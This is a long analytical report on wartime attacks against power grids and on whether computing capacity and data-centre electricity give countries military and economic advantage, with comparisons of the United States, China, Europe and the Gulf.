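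The North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO) attacked Serbia's grid during the Kosovo war of 1999. Early in May it short-circuited much of the network without destroying it. About 70% of the country lost power, but Serbian engineers restored most of the supply within about a day. Later strikes did more lasting damage and interrupted Belgrade's water supply. President Slobodan Milošević accepted NATO's terms in early June. By then Russia was pressing him to settle and NATO governments were discussing a ground invasion, so it is difficult to tell how much the blackouts influenced his decision.

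### Ukraine

Russia began large-scale attacks on Ukraine's power system in October 2022 and was still making them in December 2026. The winter of 2025–26 was the hardest of the war up to then, with millions of people losing heat and power in sub-zero temperatures (Culverwell, *Russia hits substation critical for nuclear power plant in biggest mass attack*, 2026). On 3 November 2026, Russia launched 365 drones and missiles in the year's biggest attack on the energy system. DTEK, Ukraine's largest private energy company, had to stop generating at three power stations. Nuclear plants also reduced their output until crews could repair the grid (Xinhua, *Ukraine says nuclear plants cut generating capacity after Russian attacks*, 2026).

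By 21 November the Ukrainian energy ministry had counted more than 1,000 Russian strikes on the energy grid since September (ABC News, *Russian attacks on Ukraine's energy grid intensify ahead of winter*, 2026). On 25 November some regions were without electricity for up to 16 hours a day (LB.ua, *Перші морози та посилені російські атаки. Чи витримає енергетика України нові випробування* ["First Frosts and Intensified Russian Attacks"], 2026). Russia struck the energy system more than 40 times in the first three days of December (Ukrinform, *Лише за три дні зими РФ завдала понад 40 ударів по енергетиці*, 2026). On 5 December most regions had scheduled power cuts around the clock (Ukrinform, *Від 0,5 до 3 черг*, 2026).

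People in city flats can lose almost every other utility when the power fails. ABC News describes an elderly woman in Kyiv whose heat, gas and water all stop when the electricity does. Mukhina (2026) reports in *One of largest Russian attacks yet on Ukraine's energy system* that the attack of 3 November cut off water in the capital and that many residents have started to leave.

Ukraine's forces have kept fighting. The day after the November attack, Russia's defence ministry reported shooting down 496 Ukrainian drones in one night, according to Xinhua. The ministry may have exaggerated, and Ukraine may have built the drones months earlier. Even so, one would not expect such an attack from an army crippled by blackouts. The attacks on the power system have damaged Ukraine's economy, however. Oleksandr Danylyuk of RUSI, a London defence institute, told ABC News that Russia was seeking "cumulative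 economic damage and urban destabilization".

DiXi Group, a Ukrainian energy research organisation, forecasts that Ukraine's power shortage will last until the end of March 2027 even without major new strikes. In its worst case, 5.25 TWh, or 11–12% of demand, would go unmet over the winter, as reported in Izvestia Ukraine's *Погодинні відключення світла в Україні триватимуть до кінця березня 2027 року* (2026) ("Hourly Power Cuts in Ukraine Will Last Until the End of March 2027").

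| Campaign | Power lost | Time to restore | Military effect | Civilian harm | Political result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea, 1952 | 90% | National blackout of two weeks | Slight | Farming and milling disrupted | Armistice 13 months later |
| North Vietnam, 1967 | 85% of capacity | Repeated strikes hindered repairs | Slight | Homes lost power | No change in Hanoi's policy |
| North Vietnam, 1972 | Almost 90% of capacity | Six months for Hanoi's plant | Slight | Homes lost power | Agreement in January 1973, cause disputed |
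| Iraq, 1991 | About 97% of capacity | By that summer | Disputed | Severe, through water and sewage | Defeat after a ground war |
| Serbia, 1999 | About 70% of the country at first | About a day at first, longer later | Unclear | Water supply interrupted | Settlement in June, cause disputed |
| Ukraine, 2022–26 | Up to 6.7 GW short at peak (forecast) | After March 2027 | Forces still fighting | Long cuts to power, heat and water | None by early December 2026 |

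### A bottleneck, or a burden on civilians?

Hansell and Griffith drew opposite lessons from this history. Hansell argued that electricity was the bottleneck of an industrial state at war, and that the Allies missed a chance to break Germany sooner. Griffith argued that armies and governments keep their own power supply while civilians bear the loss. In 1994 he therefore advised the United States to stop attacking national power systems in the limited wars it was likely to fight.

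Korea and Vietnam support Griffith's argument most clearly. American aircraft destroyed nearly all the power supply in both countries, but their armies kept fighting. Neither country made most of its own weapons, so their experience is a weak guide to a state that does. Germany, the best example of such a state, never faced a systematic attack on its power system. The best evidence that electricity can be a bottleneck for industry comes from Manchuria, where factories missed their production targets after the region lost less than a quarter of its electricity.

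Griffith accepts more of the bottleneck argument than his conclusion suggests. He agrees that attacks on power can slow arms production, and that they would be prudent in a long war against a country that cannot import what it needs. The war in Ukraine is long, but foreign governments supply Ukraine with weapons and neighbouring countries sell it electricity. If Griffith is right, the attacks there should cause severe civilian hardship without military collapse, and that is what has happened so far.

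He also does not discuss loads too large for backup generators. Generators can run a headquarters, a radar or an operating theatre, but they could not have run the enrichment plant at Portsmouth, which contracted for 1,800 MW around the clock. A country whose military strength depends on a few very large loads is therefore more exposed to attacks on its power system than North Vietnam was, however well its army protects its own buildings.

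The evidence is much weaker for the Tactical School's original idea, that people without electricity would force their government to make peace. Studies after the Second World War found that bombing lowered morale, but people became apathetic and seldom opposed their governments. Leaders committed to a war may also fear losing office more than losing power stations. Oliver Todd, a journalist who visited Hanoi, observed that losing electricity mattered little to people used to candles and oil lamps. It mattered much more in Iraq and Ukraine, but neither government gave in because of the blackouts. Serbia comes closest to supporting the theory, but the blackouts there were one of several pressures. The harm to civilians is also a legal question, which the 2026 strikes on data centres raised again.

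### What helped systems recover

Griffith complains that air planners repeatedly assumed a passive enemy. But governments under attack took control of the electricity supply and decided who would go without. Japan banned lifts in buildings of fewer than five floors, gave some industries "electric holidays", and charged heavily for use above a monthly quota. Germany moved factories to off-peak hours and switched off whole districts. Rationing lets a damaged system keep supplying its most important customers.

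Spare equipment greatly affected how long a country would have to ration electricity. American engineers who inspected Japan after the war found many more spare generators and transformers than an American utility would have kept. German utilities had no spares for their heavy machinery, much of which was designed for a particular plant. Transformer backlogs now run to several years, so a country without spares would probably be worse off today.

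A link to neighbouring grids can replace lost generation if the lines survive and the neighbour has power to sell. Germany imported electricity from Switzerland until February 1945. Ukraine joined the continental European grid in March 2022, and DiXi Group says that how the country gets through this winter depends partly on the terms for importing power in the evening. Iraq had spare generating capacity of its own, but the coalition destroyed most of it and left only a quarter of the transmission network working.

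Small, scattered generators are harder to eliminate, as Japan's hydroelectric plants and North Vietnam's diesel sets suggest. But diesel sets need fuel, and an American air force study suggested that they may have strained North Vietnam's petroleum supply, though it found no firm evidence. Ukraine's needs are much larger, and DiXi Group lists fuel for small generators among its main uncertainties.

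Repair crews can work quickly if the attacks stop. The coalition's bombing of Iraq ended after six weeks, and engineers then had months to work on the grid, though sanctions restricted what the country could buy. In Ukraine, repeated strikes damage equipment before crews can finish repairing it, according to Mukhina (2026) in *Russia is trying to break Ukraine's power grid before winter*. Russia's energy minister says that his country's grid is stable, but he has also listed stockpiles of equipment and mobile generators for use if plants fail, as Stanovych (2026) reports in *Russia calls its power grid stable but prepares for plant failures*. In a draft decree, his ministry acknowledges that sabotage affects electricity and heat output.

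## What does a country gain from more computing capacity?

More computing capacity can help a country build better AI models, run more copies of the models it already has, and analyse more of what its armed forces and intelligence agencies collect. These gains are harder to measure than the output of smelters and enrichment plants, which used electricity to make metal for aircraft and material for bombs. Officials could estimate how much of each they would lose if the power failed. Most of the evidence on AI is about what it can do, with very little on how much more a country could do with twice as many chips.

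### Better models

Engineers train a model by repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers to improve its output. With more chips, they can train a larger model, or give it more data and practice problems. Researchers also need chips to test which changes are worth a full training run. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, argues that the advantage compounds, because a stronger model brings in more customers and helps its developer build the next one.

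The most direct evidence comes from companies, and it suggests that chips are necessary to compete but far from enough to ensure success. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* counts only five companies that have been able to spend the billions of dollars a leading model costs, and judges that three of them are not succeeding despite the spending. Elon Musk's xAI built two huge data centres in record time, and Meta has spent heavily despite constant changes of leadership, but neither is among the leaders.

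Comparisons between countries are less direct. In 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters and China had 14%, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. In March 2026 the best American model was only 2.7% ahead of its Chinese rival, according to a summary of Stanford University's AI Index on BestHub, a narrower lead than one would expect if capacity alone determined the quality of models. Both figures are imperfect measures. The first is based on where clusters are located rather than who rents them, and a small gap in test scores might separate a model that can finish a long task from one that gets stuck.

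### More copies at work

A trained model is a file that its owner can load onto as many chips as are available. Each copy can work on something different, so computing capacity limits how much work gets done at once. A country cannot produce many more programmers or analysts in a year, but with more capacity it could run more copies of a model that does part of their job.

The rent that customers pay for computing is fairly direct evidence that they find it useful. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a new 100 MW data centre, once it is full, earns nearly $200 million a month:

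$200 million × 12 = $2.4 billion a year

The figure is a much weaker measure of national gain, because many of the customers may be in other countries and rents would fall if everyone built at once.

The main AI model providers reported three times as many active users as a year earlier and five times the revenue, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. However, the agency reports only initial signs of a productivity boost in some sectors.

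Advocates often cite local economic figures, but these don't measure what a country gains from more computing capacity. CSIS credits data centres with 74,000 jobs and $9.1 billion a year of Virginia's economic output, but much of that comes from construction, and a typical large site has little more than 50 permanent jobs. Builders would have earned as much from any other project that cost the same. A law firm in Virginia also gets little more out of an AI model than one in Ohio, since both use it over a network.

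### How armed forces rent computing

The Pentagon has its own servers but also rents computing from the big commercial cloud companies. Its main contract, the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability (JWCC), dates from December 2022 and is worth up to $9 billion. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle compete for individual orders and offer unclassified, secret and top secret service. A unit that needs computing takes its request to the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), compares the companies' services and prices, and places an order. AFCEA's *Lofty Goals for the Next Version of the Military Cloud* reports that this process takes 45 working days on average.

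The Pentagon pays only for what it orders under JWCC, up to the $9 billion ceiling. MeriTalk's *DISA Reports Growth in JWCC Cloud Orders* puts total orders at more than $3.9 billion. DISA nevertheless expects to need more, and in September 2026 it asked for offers on a successor contract worth up to $21.6 billion over ten years and open only to American hyperscalers (Edwards, 2026, *DISA Seeks Offers for $21.6B JWCC UCM Core Cloud IDIQ*).

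Armed forces use the same cloud companies as banks and ride-hailing apps, but those companies had to create separate environments for classified work, which their commercial customers had never needed. Kahn (2026), in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, therefore goes a little too far in writing that military networks now run on the same commercial infrastructure. The US Navy also gets private infrastructure and dedicated connections through JWCC, and expects them to reduce the risk of network disruption, according to DVIDS's *Department of the Navy announces cloud computing task orders* (2026). Outsiders cannot easily judge how much protection this gives. After Iran struck Amazon data centres in the Gulf in March 2026, for example, they could not tell whether American military work had suffered.

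### AI in the operations against Iran

The United States and Israel began striking Iran on 28 February 2026. In the first 24 hours American forces hit more than 1,000 targets with the help of Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* calls this ten times what was possible before Maven. By 11 March the total had passed 5,500, according to DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran*.

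Maven puts drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and documents on a single map. Image-recognition models draw a yellow box around anything that might be a target, and analysts check the labels. The software then ranks the aircraft or missiles that could reach the target, and an officer can order the strike from the same screen. Language models answer analysts' questions and look for patterns across thousands of detections. The one in use was Claude, made by the American company Anthropic. It summarises information and has no connection to weapons, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*

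Officials have confirmed only part of this account. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the operation, said that AI tools had turned hours or days of work into seconds and that humans always made the final decision to shoot, but he did not name the tools. The evidence for Claude's role in the campaign comes from press reports, mainly a Washington Post story that The News reprinted as *Anthropic’s AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026).

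The best published measurement of Maven's effect comes from exercises in 2023 and 2024, before the war. An American army corps with about 20 people in its targeting cell matched the performance of a cell that had more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. CSIS also cites an anonymous official's estimate that image recognition makes targeting ten times faster and that language models make it five times faster again.

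The Iran campaign is good evidence that AI software speeds up targeting. But no published account includes how much computing Maven used, so the campaign provides little evidence that more chips would speed up targeting further. Much of the gain seems to come from joining up data. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran Maven, said that analysts used to spend 97% of their time obtaining information and 3% analysing it.

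The language models may need surprisingly little capacity. From Palantir's growth claims, CSIS infers that Maven has roughly 80,000 users. Suppose that each sends 100 simple text queries a day, at the IEA's generous figure of 1 watt-hour each:

80,000 × 100 × 1 Wh = 8,000 kWh a day, or 333 kW on average

Three racks of Blackwell chips could supply that. If the users relied on agents that took a hundred times as much energy per query, they would need about 33 MW, a third of the power of a large AI data centre.

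Image analysis is a better reason to want more capacity. In 2022 an executive of the satellite company Maxar told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to go through a day of its pictures. Examining each picture with a model takes computing power, so an intelligence agency with more chips can look at more of what it collects, if people have time to check the results.

Time to check data may be scarcer than computing capacity. Defense One (2026) warned that the push for speed could overwhelm planners' ability to validate data. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* reports that an American strike on a school in Minab killed nearly 200 civilians, apparently because of faulty historical data. RUSI blames human error but considers it almost certain that AI tools had some part in preparing the strike. More computing would not have corrected the data, and faster planning leaves less time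 for someone to notice that a record is wrong.

The Pentagon also found out how much it depended on one supplier. It declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk because the company refused to drop contract terms that restricted Claude's use for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In the middle of the campaign, the Pentagon's AI chief said that even starting the transition to another model would take more than a month, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Spare chips would have made little difference, because the delay came from approving another company's model for classified networks and connecting it to everything that used the old one.

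### Computing on bases and vehicles

A distant data centre is no use to a military unit that cannot connect to it. DISA's new contract therefore requires service at the "tactical edge", including places where an enemy blocks the connection or it is slow and intermittent. The current contract already provides portable devices for this.

Distance also causes delay. Light takes about 50 milliseconds to travel through 10,000 km of optical fibre, so a reply from a data centre that far away takes at least a tenth of a second. An analyst reading a report wouldn't notice the delay, but a crew defending a ship against missiles might. The Pentagon is putting AI data centres on its bases, and ClearanceJobs' *AI Data Centers on Military Bases Signal Upgraded Missions* (2026) says the reasons are shorter delays, better security and control of sensitive data.

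A military vehicle has little power or cooling to spare, so it has to run smaller models than a data centre can. Large data centres matter most to such vehicles before the fighting, when engineers train and update the models. *Data Centers at Risk* (2025), from the Philadelphia think tank FPRI, calls computing a new form of logistics that moves information to the decision-maker as older supply chains moved oil to the front. But while a vehicle without fuel soon stops, an onboard model keeps working after it loses its link to the data centre, though its information gradually goes out of date.

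### The case that capacity is decisive

David Deptula, a retired air force general and dean of the Mitchell Institute for Aerospace Studies, calls data centres and their power supply "foundational to American military power" in *Blocking the construction of data centers is a national security risk* (Washington Post, 28 May 2026). He argues that long-range weapons, missile defences and autonomous systems all need data infrastructure to connect, train and sustain them, and that a country unable to store and process data will not deter a strong opponent. He concludes that the country with the best infrastructure will have "a decisive advantage in the next era of warfare" (reported in Ma, 2026, *Data centers could help determine who wins the next war*).

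Deptula is surely right about a country with no computing, but he does not show what happens to the country with the second-largest amount, which is the case that matters for a race with China. He expects China to remain behind the United States in 2030 even if it doubles its capacity, but does not say how much the American lead would have to shrink to hurt the United States in battle.

Pentagon officials mostly defend the software. In March 2026 the deputy secretary of defense, Steve Feinberg, ordered that Maven become a permanent programme with its own place in the budget, to preserve a "data-driven decision advantage". Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, recalled wondering what would happen if the software went down or refused a request during a fight. His concern is a reason to want a dependable supply rather than a larger one.

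The most convincing evidence that AI companies and the hyperscalers that serve them offer for their case is how much they spend. The largest American technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing in 2026, roughly 2% of the country's economic output, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. They clearly expect to sell what they build, but a product can be profitable without being a source of national power.

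Phillips-Robins and colleagues give a better argument than these. A government can add computing capacity faster than it can train talent, and it cannot stockpile AI services for a crisis, when a foreign provider might restrict access. If better models also speed up the research that produces the next models, a lead of a few months could grow rather than shrink. Only this last claim would justify the word "decisive", and it depends on how much of AI research the models can do and how much a shortage of chips slows that research.

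Some academic work assumes, without demonstrating it, that more computing capacity makes a state more powerful. In *AI Sovereignty*, Clancy and Naugle (2026) model two rival states and assume that a state's power in AI depends on the total calculations per second it can perform. They acknowledge that their assumptions are open to debate. They also compare AI with air forces, in which a few modern fighters can beat many old ones, and this is hard to reconcile with measuring power by total quantity.

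### The case for adoption

The IEA reports that the energy needed for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year. At that rate, a country with a tenth of the leader's electricity for AI could do this year what the leader did last year. It might not need to train its own models, because developers publish the internal numbers, or weights, of some models for anyone to download, and the best of these trail the leading closed models by only months.

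However, the leader benefits from the same efficiency gains, so the gap in capacity stays as wide as before. A country with a fixed job, such as translating a certain number of intercepted messages, will need fewer chips each year, but one that has to find flaws in software before its rival does may need as many as it can get. People also keep finding more demanding uses, such as agents and video generation, which can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy per query as simple text. If the 10 billion daily queries in the IEA's example each took 100 watt-hours instead of one, they would use 365 TWh a year, three-quarters of what all the world's data centres used in 2025.

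Jeffrey Ding, co-author of the test for strategic assets, makes a different objection. According to a summary in Good Authority's *Who will win the AI race?* (2025), he argues in his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* that leadership depends less on breakthrough inventions than on spreading new technologies through the economy. In an interview reposted in *China vs. USA* (2026), he says he expects the contest between the two countries to be a "diffusion marathon" lasting decades. On this view, a few months' lead in models matters much less than whether ordinary firms know how to use them.

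Ding's argument has some direct support, since energy companies and the Pentagon both face problems that more chips would not solve. Energy companies surveyed by the IEA named a lack of digital skills as the largest barrier to using AI, and fragmented data also held them back. In April 2025 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the Pentagon's plan to connect all its forces suffered from duplicated work, restrictive data rules and a lack of measurable goals.

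Ding's argument does not automatically favour China. The IEA says that China is particularly focused on applying AI across its economy, but Ding told ChinaTalk that he thinks China is worse at spreading technology than at inventing it. A survey from July 2024 found 83% of Chinese organisations using generative AI, against 65% of American ones, but other surveys contradict it, and CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* concludes that a Chinese advantage is unproven.

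Computing capacity and AI adoption also depend on each other. A company that gives every employee an AI agent needs far more computing capacity than one that gives them a chatbot. If Ding is right and AI spreads widely, demand for the chips to run it will rise.

### What each side would have to show

People who think computing capacity is decisive would have to find valuable work that goes undone for lack of chips, such as satellite images that nobody examines or experiments that researchers cannot run. They would also have to show that a lead of a few months in AI models changes results. An inexpensive exercise could test this by giving two equally trained staffs the same data and software, but one the newest model and the other a model from six months earlier, and comparing their decisions as well as their speed. Repeating the exercise with different numbers of chips would show where extra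 capacity stops helping.

Ding's argument would need evidence that countries with modest computing capacity benefit as much from AI as those with the most, and that they could continue to do so in a war, when they might be unable to rent computing abroad.

China may provide the best evidence. It has more than enough electricity and land for every chip it can plausibly make, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, but American export controls restrict its access to the most advanced ones. The case for capacity will look weak if Chinese firms and armed forces gain as much from AI as their American counterparts with a fraction of the computing. Deptula's view will look closer to the truth if they have the skills and the demand but must ration access to their models.

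## How much electricity do data centres use, and which countries have them?

China and the United States are much easier to compare on electricity than on computing. Utilities meter the power they sell and governments publish the totals, but most technology companies do not disclose how much electricity each data centre uses or how many chips it holds. Most figures on data centres are therefore estimates, and some of the largest are for sites that have not been built.

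### The world total

The IEA estimates that data centres used 485 TWh of electricity in 2025, 17% more than in 2024. Consumption at AI-focused sites rose by 50%, while total global electricity demand grew by 3%, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. In April 2026 the agency projected that data centres would use 950 TWh in 2030. In its November outlook, it projected roughly 1,000 TWh for that year if governments follow their stated policies, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy consumption could double by 2030 straining grids, IEA warns* (2026).

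Data centres' average draw would roughly double, from 55 GW in 2025 to between 108 and 114 GW in 2030. Their share of the world's electricity would rise from just under 2% to about 3%. In its 2025 projections, the IEA expected data centres to account for less than a tenth of the growth in world electricity demand to 2030, behind uses such as industry, electric vehicles and air conditioning.

The IEA's April projection that data centres' electricity consumption will double by 2030 implies growth of about 14% a year, down from 17%. If consumption kept growing by 17% a year, it would reach about 1,060 TWh in 2030, but the IEA thinks shortages of equipment and chips make such fast growth less likely.

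The agency bases its model on the number of servers that the industry expects to ship. Analysts can then turn machines into energy with a formula like the one that Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress*, use:

energy = chips × power per chip × share of time in use × hours × power usage effectiveness

Suppose a site has 100,000 chips, each drawing 1.5 kW including its share of the server's power, and a power usage effectiveness of 1.2. It would use 0.95 TWh a year if the chips ran 60% of the time and 1.26 TWh if they ran 80% of the time. Both figures are plausible, since Epoch AI's *Data centers* gives 60–80% of capacity as the typical average draw of a large AI site. Two estimates based on the same chip shipments could therefore differ by a third.

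Past revisions have been much larger than the gap between the two projections for 2030. An older IEA forecast, reproduced on the blog barnoldlaw (2024), put electricity use by data centres in the European Union at slightly below 100 TWh in 2022 and projected about 300 TWh for China by 2026. The agency's later figures imply about 62 TWh for Europe in 2024 and 280 TWh for China in 2030. Europe's use is very unlikely to have fallen by a third in two years, so the change must come mostly from the method.

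The IEA's scenarios for data centres' electricity use in 2035 range from about 700 TWh, if people adopt AI slowly, to more than 1,700 TWh, if they adopt it quickly and suppliers keep up with demand. These totals are equivalent to average power use of about 80 GW and 194 GW.

### The United States, China, Europe and the Gulf

The United States used 45% of the world's data-centre electricity in 2024, China 25% and Europe 15%, according to NS Energy's *Energy and AI*. Developing countries other than China have over two-thirds of the world's people but less than 10% of its data-centre capacity, according to the IEA's *Understanding the energy-AI nexus*.

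| Measure | United States | China | Europe | Gulf | Type of figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre electricity, 2024 | 180 TWh | 104 TWh | 62 TWh | – | Estimated |
| Average draw, 2024 | 21 GW | 12 GW | 7 GW | – | Estimated |
| Growth by 2030 | +240 TWh | +175 TWh | +45 TWh | – | Projected |
| Share of AI computing, 2025 | 75–78% | 11–15% | Part of the remaining 10–12% | Part of the remaining 10–12% | Estimated |
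| All electricity, 2025 | 4,195 TWh | About 10,400 TWh | About 2,800 TWh (EU) | Roughly 600 TWh (Saudi Arabia and UAE) | Mostly metered |
| New generating capacity, 2025 | About 50 GW | About 540 GW | About 80 GW (EU) | – | Reported by industry and governments |

The American electricity total comes from the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the government's energy statistics agency, as reported in Energy Connects' *Record US power demand brings AI-energy nexus into sharp focus*. The Chinese totals come from China's National Energy Administration.

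China produces well over twice as much electricity as the United States and in 2025 added about ten times as much generating capacity. The capacity comparison overstates China's lead somewhat, because most of the new capacity was solar and wind, which generate far less over a year than their maximum output. But China's electricity consumption also grew by roughly 500 TWh in 2025, about as much as all the world's data centres used.

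The same amount of new computing therefore puts a much heavier burden on the US power supply than on China's. The IEA projects that American data centres will add an average of 40 TWh of demand a year between 2024 and 2030. The EIA expects total US demand to rise by 53 TWh in 2026 and 131 TWh in 2027, so data centres could make up a large part of the increase. Chinese data centres would add about 29 TWh a year, or 6% of China's electricity growth in 2025. China's surplus power is less useful without chips, and Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing as Nvidia in 2026.

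The estimates of AI computing are less reliable than those of electricity. The ranges in the table combine Epoch AI's 2025 supercomputer figures, as quoted by Human Progress, with those in Visuals for Humans' *Compute Power by Geography*, which puts China's share at only 10.8%. Visuals for Humans could use only 482 of the 786 clusters in a related Epoch AI dataset, because the rest lacked a confirmed location or performance figure. If Chinese clusters were excluded more often than others, this estimate of China's share is too low.

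These shares also depend on whether data centres are counted by location or by owner. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. Some of it is outside the United States, and the companies may not control those sites in a crisis.

### Measuring AI sites from above

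Epoch AI often judges how much power a site can use from its cooling equipment, which is usually visible in satellite images and has to match the heat from the chips. Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets out the calculation:

computing power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The researchers then infer the type and number of chips from what the owner has been buying. At one Google site, their model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, almost exactly the figure in a permit. They think a typical estimate of computing power has an 80% chance of being within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. They have also made larger mistakes. They once misidentified the type of cooling at a Microsoft site and calculated 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of its size.

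In late 2026, Epoch AI's database covered 99 sites with a total capacity of 20.4 GW, including 15.7 GW for computing equipment. Running at 60–80% of total capacity, they would use 107–143 TWh a year. Epoch AI estimates that it has found 46% of the world's AI computing, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. Most of the sites are in the United States, so the database is better evidence about individual sites than about national shares.

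The list of the largest sites changes quickly because the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Colossus 2, a Memphis site owned by Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, now ranks first in the database with 1,246 MW for computing, ahead of the Amazon campus that serves Anthropic.

A site's power is a poor guide to how much computing it can do. Epoch AI measures computing in "H100 equivalents", the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match a site's performance. The Amazon campus has 1,037 MW of power and 818,000 H100 equivalents. A site in Abilene, Texas, that Oracle runs for OpenAI has less power (824 MW) but more computing (1,019,000 H100 equivalents) because it uses different chips.

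The gap is wider for Chinese chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has 170 MW for computing and 81,000 H100 equivalents:

Horinger: 170,000 kW ÷ 81,000 = 2.1 kW per H100 equivalent

Colossus 2: 1,246,000 kW ÷ 1,475,000 = 0.84 kW per H100 equivalent

On these estimates, Huawei's hardware needs about two and a half times as much electricity for the same computing. This helps explain why China uses a quarter of the world's data-centre electricity but has a much smaller share of the world's AI computing, although ordinary web and business services also use much of the electricity.

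### What countries have only announced

The Gulf looks far more important in announcements than in figures for existing sites. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* lists a 5 GW project in the United Arab Emirates and three projects in Saudi Arabia, one of 1.5 GW and two of 1 GW each. At full capacity, the four projects would use about 74 TWh a year, roughly an eighth of the electricity the two countries now generate.

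Some rankings count such plans as working computers. TRG Datacenters' *The World's Top AI Superpowers in 2025* puts the UAE second in the world with 23.1 million H100 equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimated that manufacturers had delivered only about 15 million worldwide, so TRG's figure must include chips that had not yet been made.

Europe has the same problem on a smaller scale. Most of its AI computing is in the Nordic countries, but *Europe 2031* forecasts that France will have 37% of Europe's total by 2031, assuming companies complete most of the projects they have announced. In Britain, 140 proposed data centres would need 50 GW, according to the IET's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030*. This is more than the country's peak demand and nearly as much as the world's data centres drew on average in 2025, though developers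 will not build all of it.

Announcements are more informative when researchers screen them. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) identifies 391 AI-oriented sites that could reach 48.5 GW by 2030 under disclosed plans. These sites are 4% of the facilities in the dataset but would have 29% of the power capacity, which implies about 167 GW for all data centres. The IEA projects an average draw of 108 to 114 GW, about two-thirds of that capacity. This is a plausible rate of use, so the two estimates are compatible, though delays could lower both.

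### Why data centres cluster

Nearly half of American data-centre capacity is in five regional clusters, according to NS Energy. Yutong Ma (2026), in *Data Center Agglomeration and Power Infrastructure Capacity in the United States*, names Northern Virginia, Dallas–Fort Worth and Phoenix as the main clusters and says data centres concentrate there because of affordable wholesale electricity, good fibre-optic connections and state tax incentives.

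Northern Virginia's early advantage has lasted because each new data centre made the area more useful to the next. Networks began to exchange traffic there in the early 1990s, at one of the first large internet exchange points, and telecommunications companies laid fibre to reach it. Later data centres could use the same fibre and hire from the same pool of builders and technicians. Cloud companies can also copy data between nearby buildings with very little delay, which their availability zones depend on.

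Loudoun County, in the middle of this cluster, is large enough to distort national statistics. Ma compared data-centre floor space with new power plants in 3,005 American counties from 2010 to 2024. When a county's floor space rose about 2.7-fold, its newly added generating capacity rose by 3 MW on average. Capping extreme values such as Loudoun's reduced that increase to 2 MW.

Even 3 MW would supply only 23 racks of Blackwell chips, so the clusters must get most of their power from plants elsewhere. But Ma had no data on plant closures or imported electricity, so cannot say how individual counties met the extra demand.

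The Carnegie Endowment (2026) disputes the usual emphasis on cheap power and tax breaks. In its model, opening a 100 MW American data centre a year late costs more than $500 million over the site's life, so a company should be willing to pay double the usual price for electricity to open a year sooner. Tax and fibre can explain where companies built over the past 30 years, but speed may matter more to a company choosing a site now.

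AI sites have also begun to spread beyond the old clusters, perhaps because training can be done farther from users. Epoch AI's database has 15 sites in Texas, seven each in Ohio and Virginia, and four each in Nebraska and Iowa. China's government has a more direct role in deciding where computing goes. Its plan to move computing to the country's west aimed for a national capacity of 300 billion billion calculations a second in 2025, according to *More than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025).

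### A forecast of where AI data centres will go

Chen and colleagues tried to predict where six American companies will build data centres by 2030. They collected company reports, policy documents and news stories from 2015 to 2025 and used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI language model, to estimate which places each company was likely to choose. Places mentioned often and favourably received higher probabilities. The researchers then estimated each region's data-centre demand and divided it by the electricity the region generates, a ratio they call the Power Stress Index.

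The paper concludes that North America, Western Europe and the Asia–Pacific, which contain most of the world's rich economies, will have more than 90% of the six companies' AI computing. Fewer than ten American states and foreign countries would together account for nearly two-thirds of the demand. Ireland's index is close to 0.5, Oregon's is above 0.25 and Virginia's is between 0.20 and 0.30, while Texas and Japan are below 0.10.

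The language model has less influence on the study's total than one might expect. Chen and colleagues project that the six companies' consumption will rise from 118 TWh in 2024 to between 239 and 295 TWh in 2030. But they also assume that consumption at existing sites grows by 10% a year:

118 TWh × 1.10⁶ = 209 TWh

Most of the projected total therefore follows from that one assumption. The researchers find that the total fits the IEA's forecast, but this comparison does not test whether they have the locations right.

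The study's locations are doubtful. Companies write enthusiastically about places where they want permits or subsidies, so a favourable press release is weak evidence that they will build there. The study also allocates the companies' existing consumption by number of sites, so a small building counts as much as a huge campus. It leaves out Chinese companies and SpaceXAI, which owns the largest site in Epoch AI's database.

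Another weakness of the Power Stress Index is that it excludes electricity from outside the region. Virginia shares a large grid with neighbouring states and can import power from them. Ireland would have much more trouble at the same ratio because it is an island with few links to other grids.

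## What limits the building of data centres: electricity, chips, money or public consent?

A developer needs a grid connection, electrical equipment, chips, money and local permission to open a data centre, and the last of these to arrive determines the opening date. In 2026 a shortage of memory chips limited how many AI servers the industry could make, and the wait for electricity limited where companies could run them. Investors and local governments can also stop a project that has everything else it needs.

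### The wait for electricity

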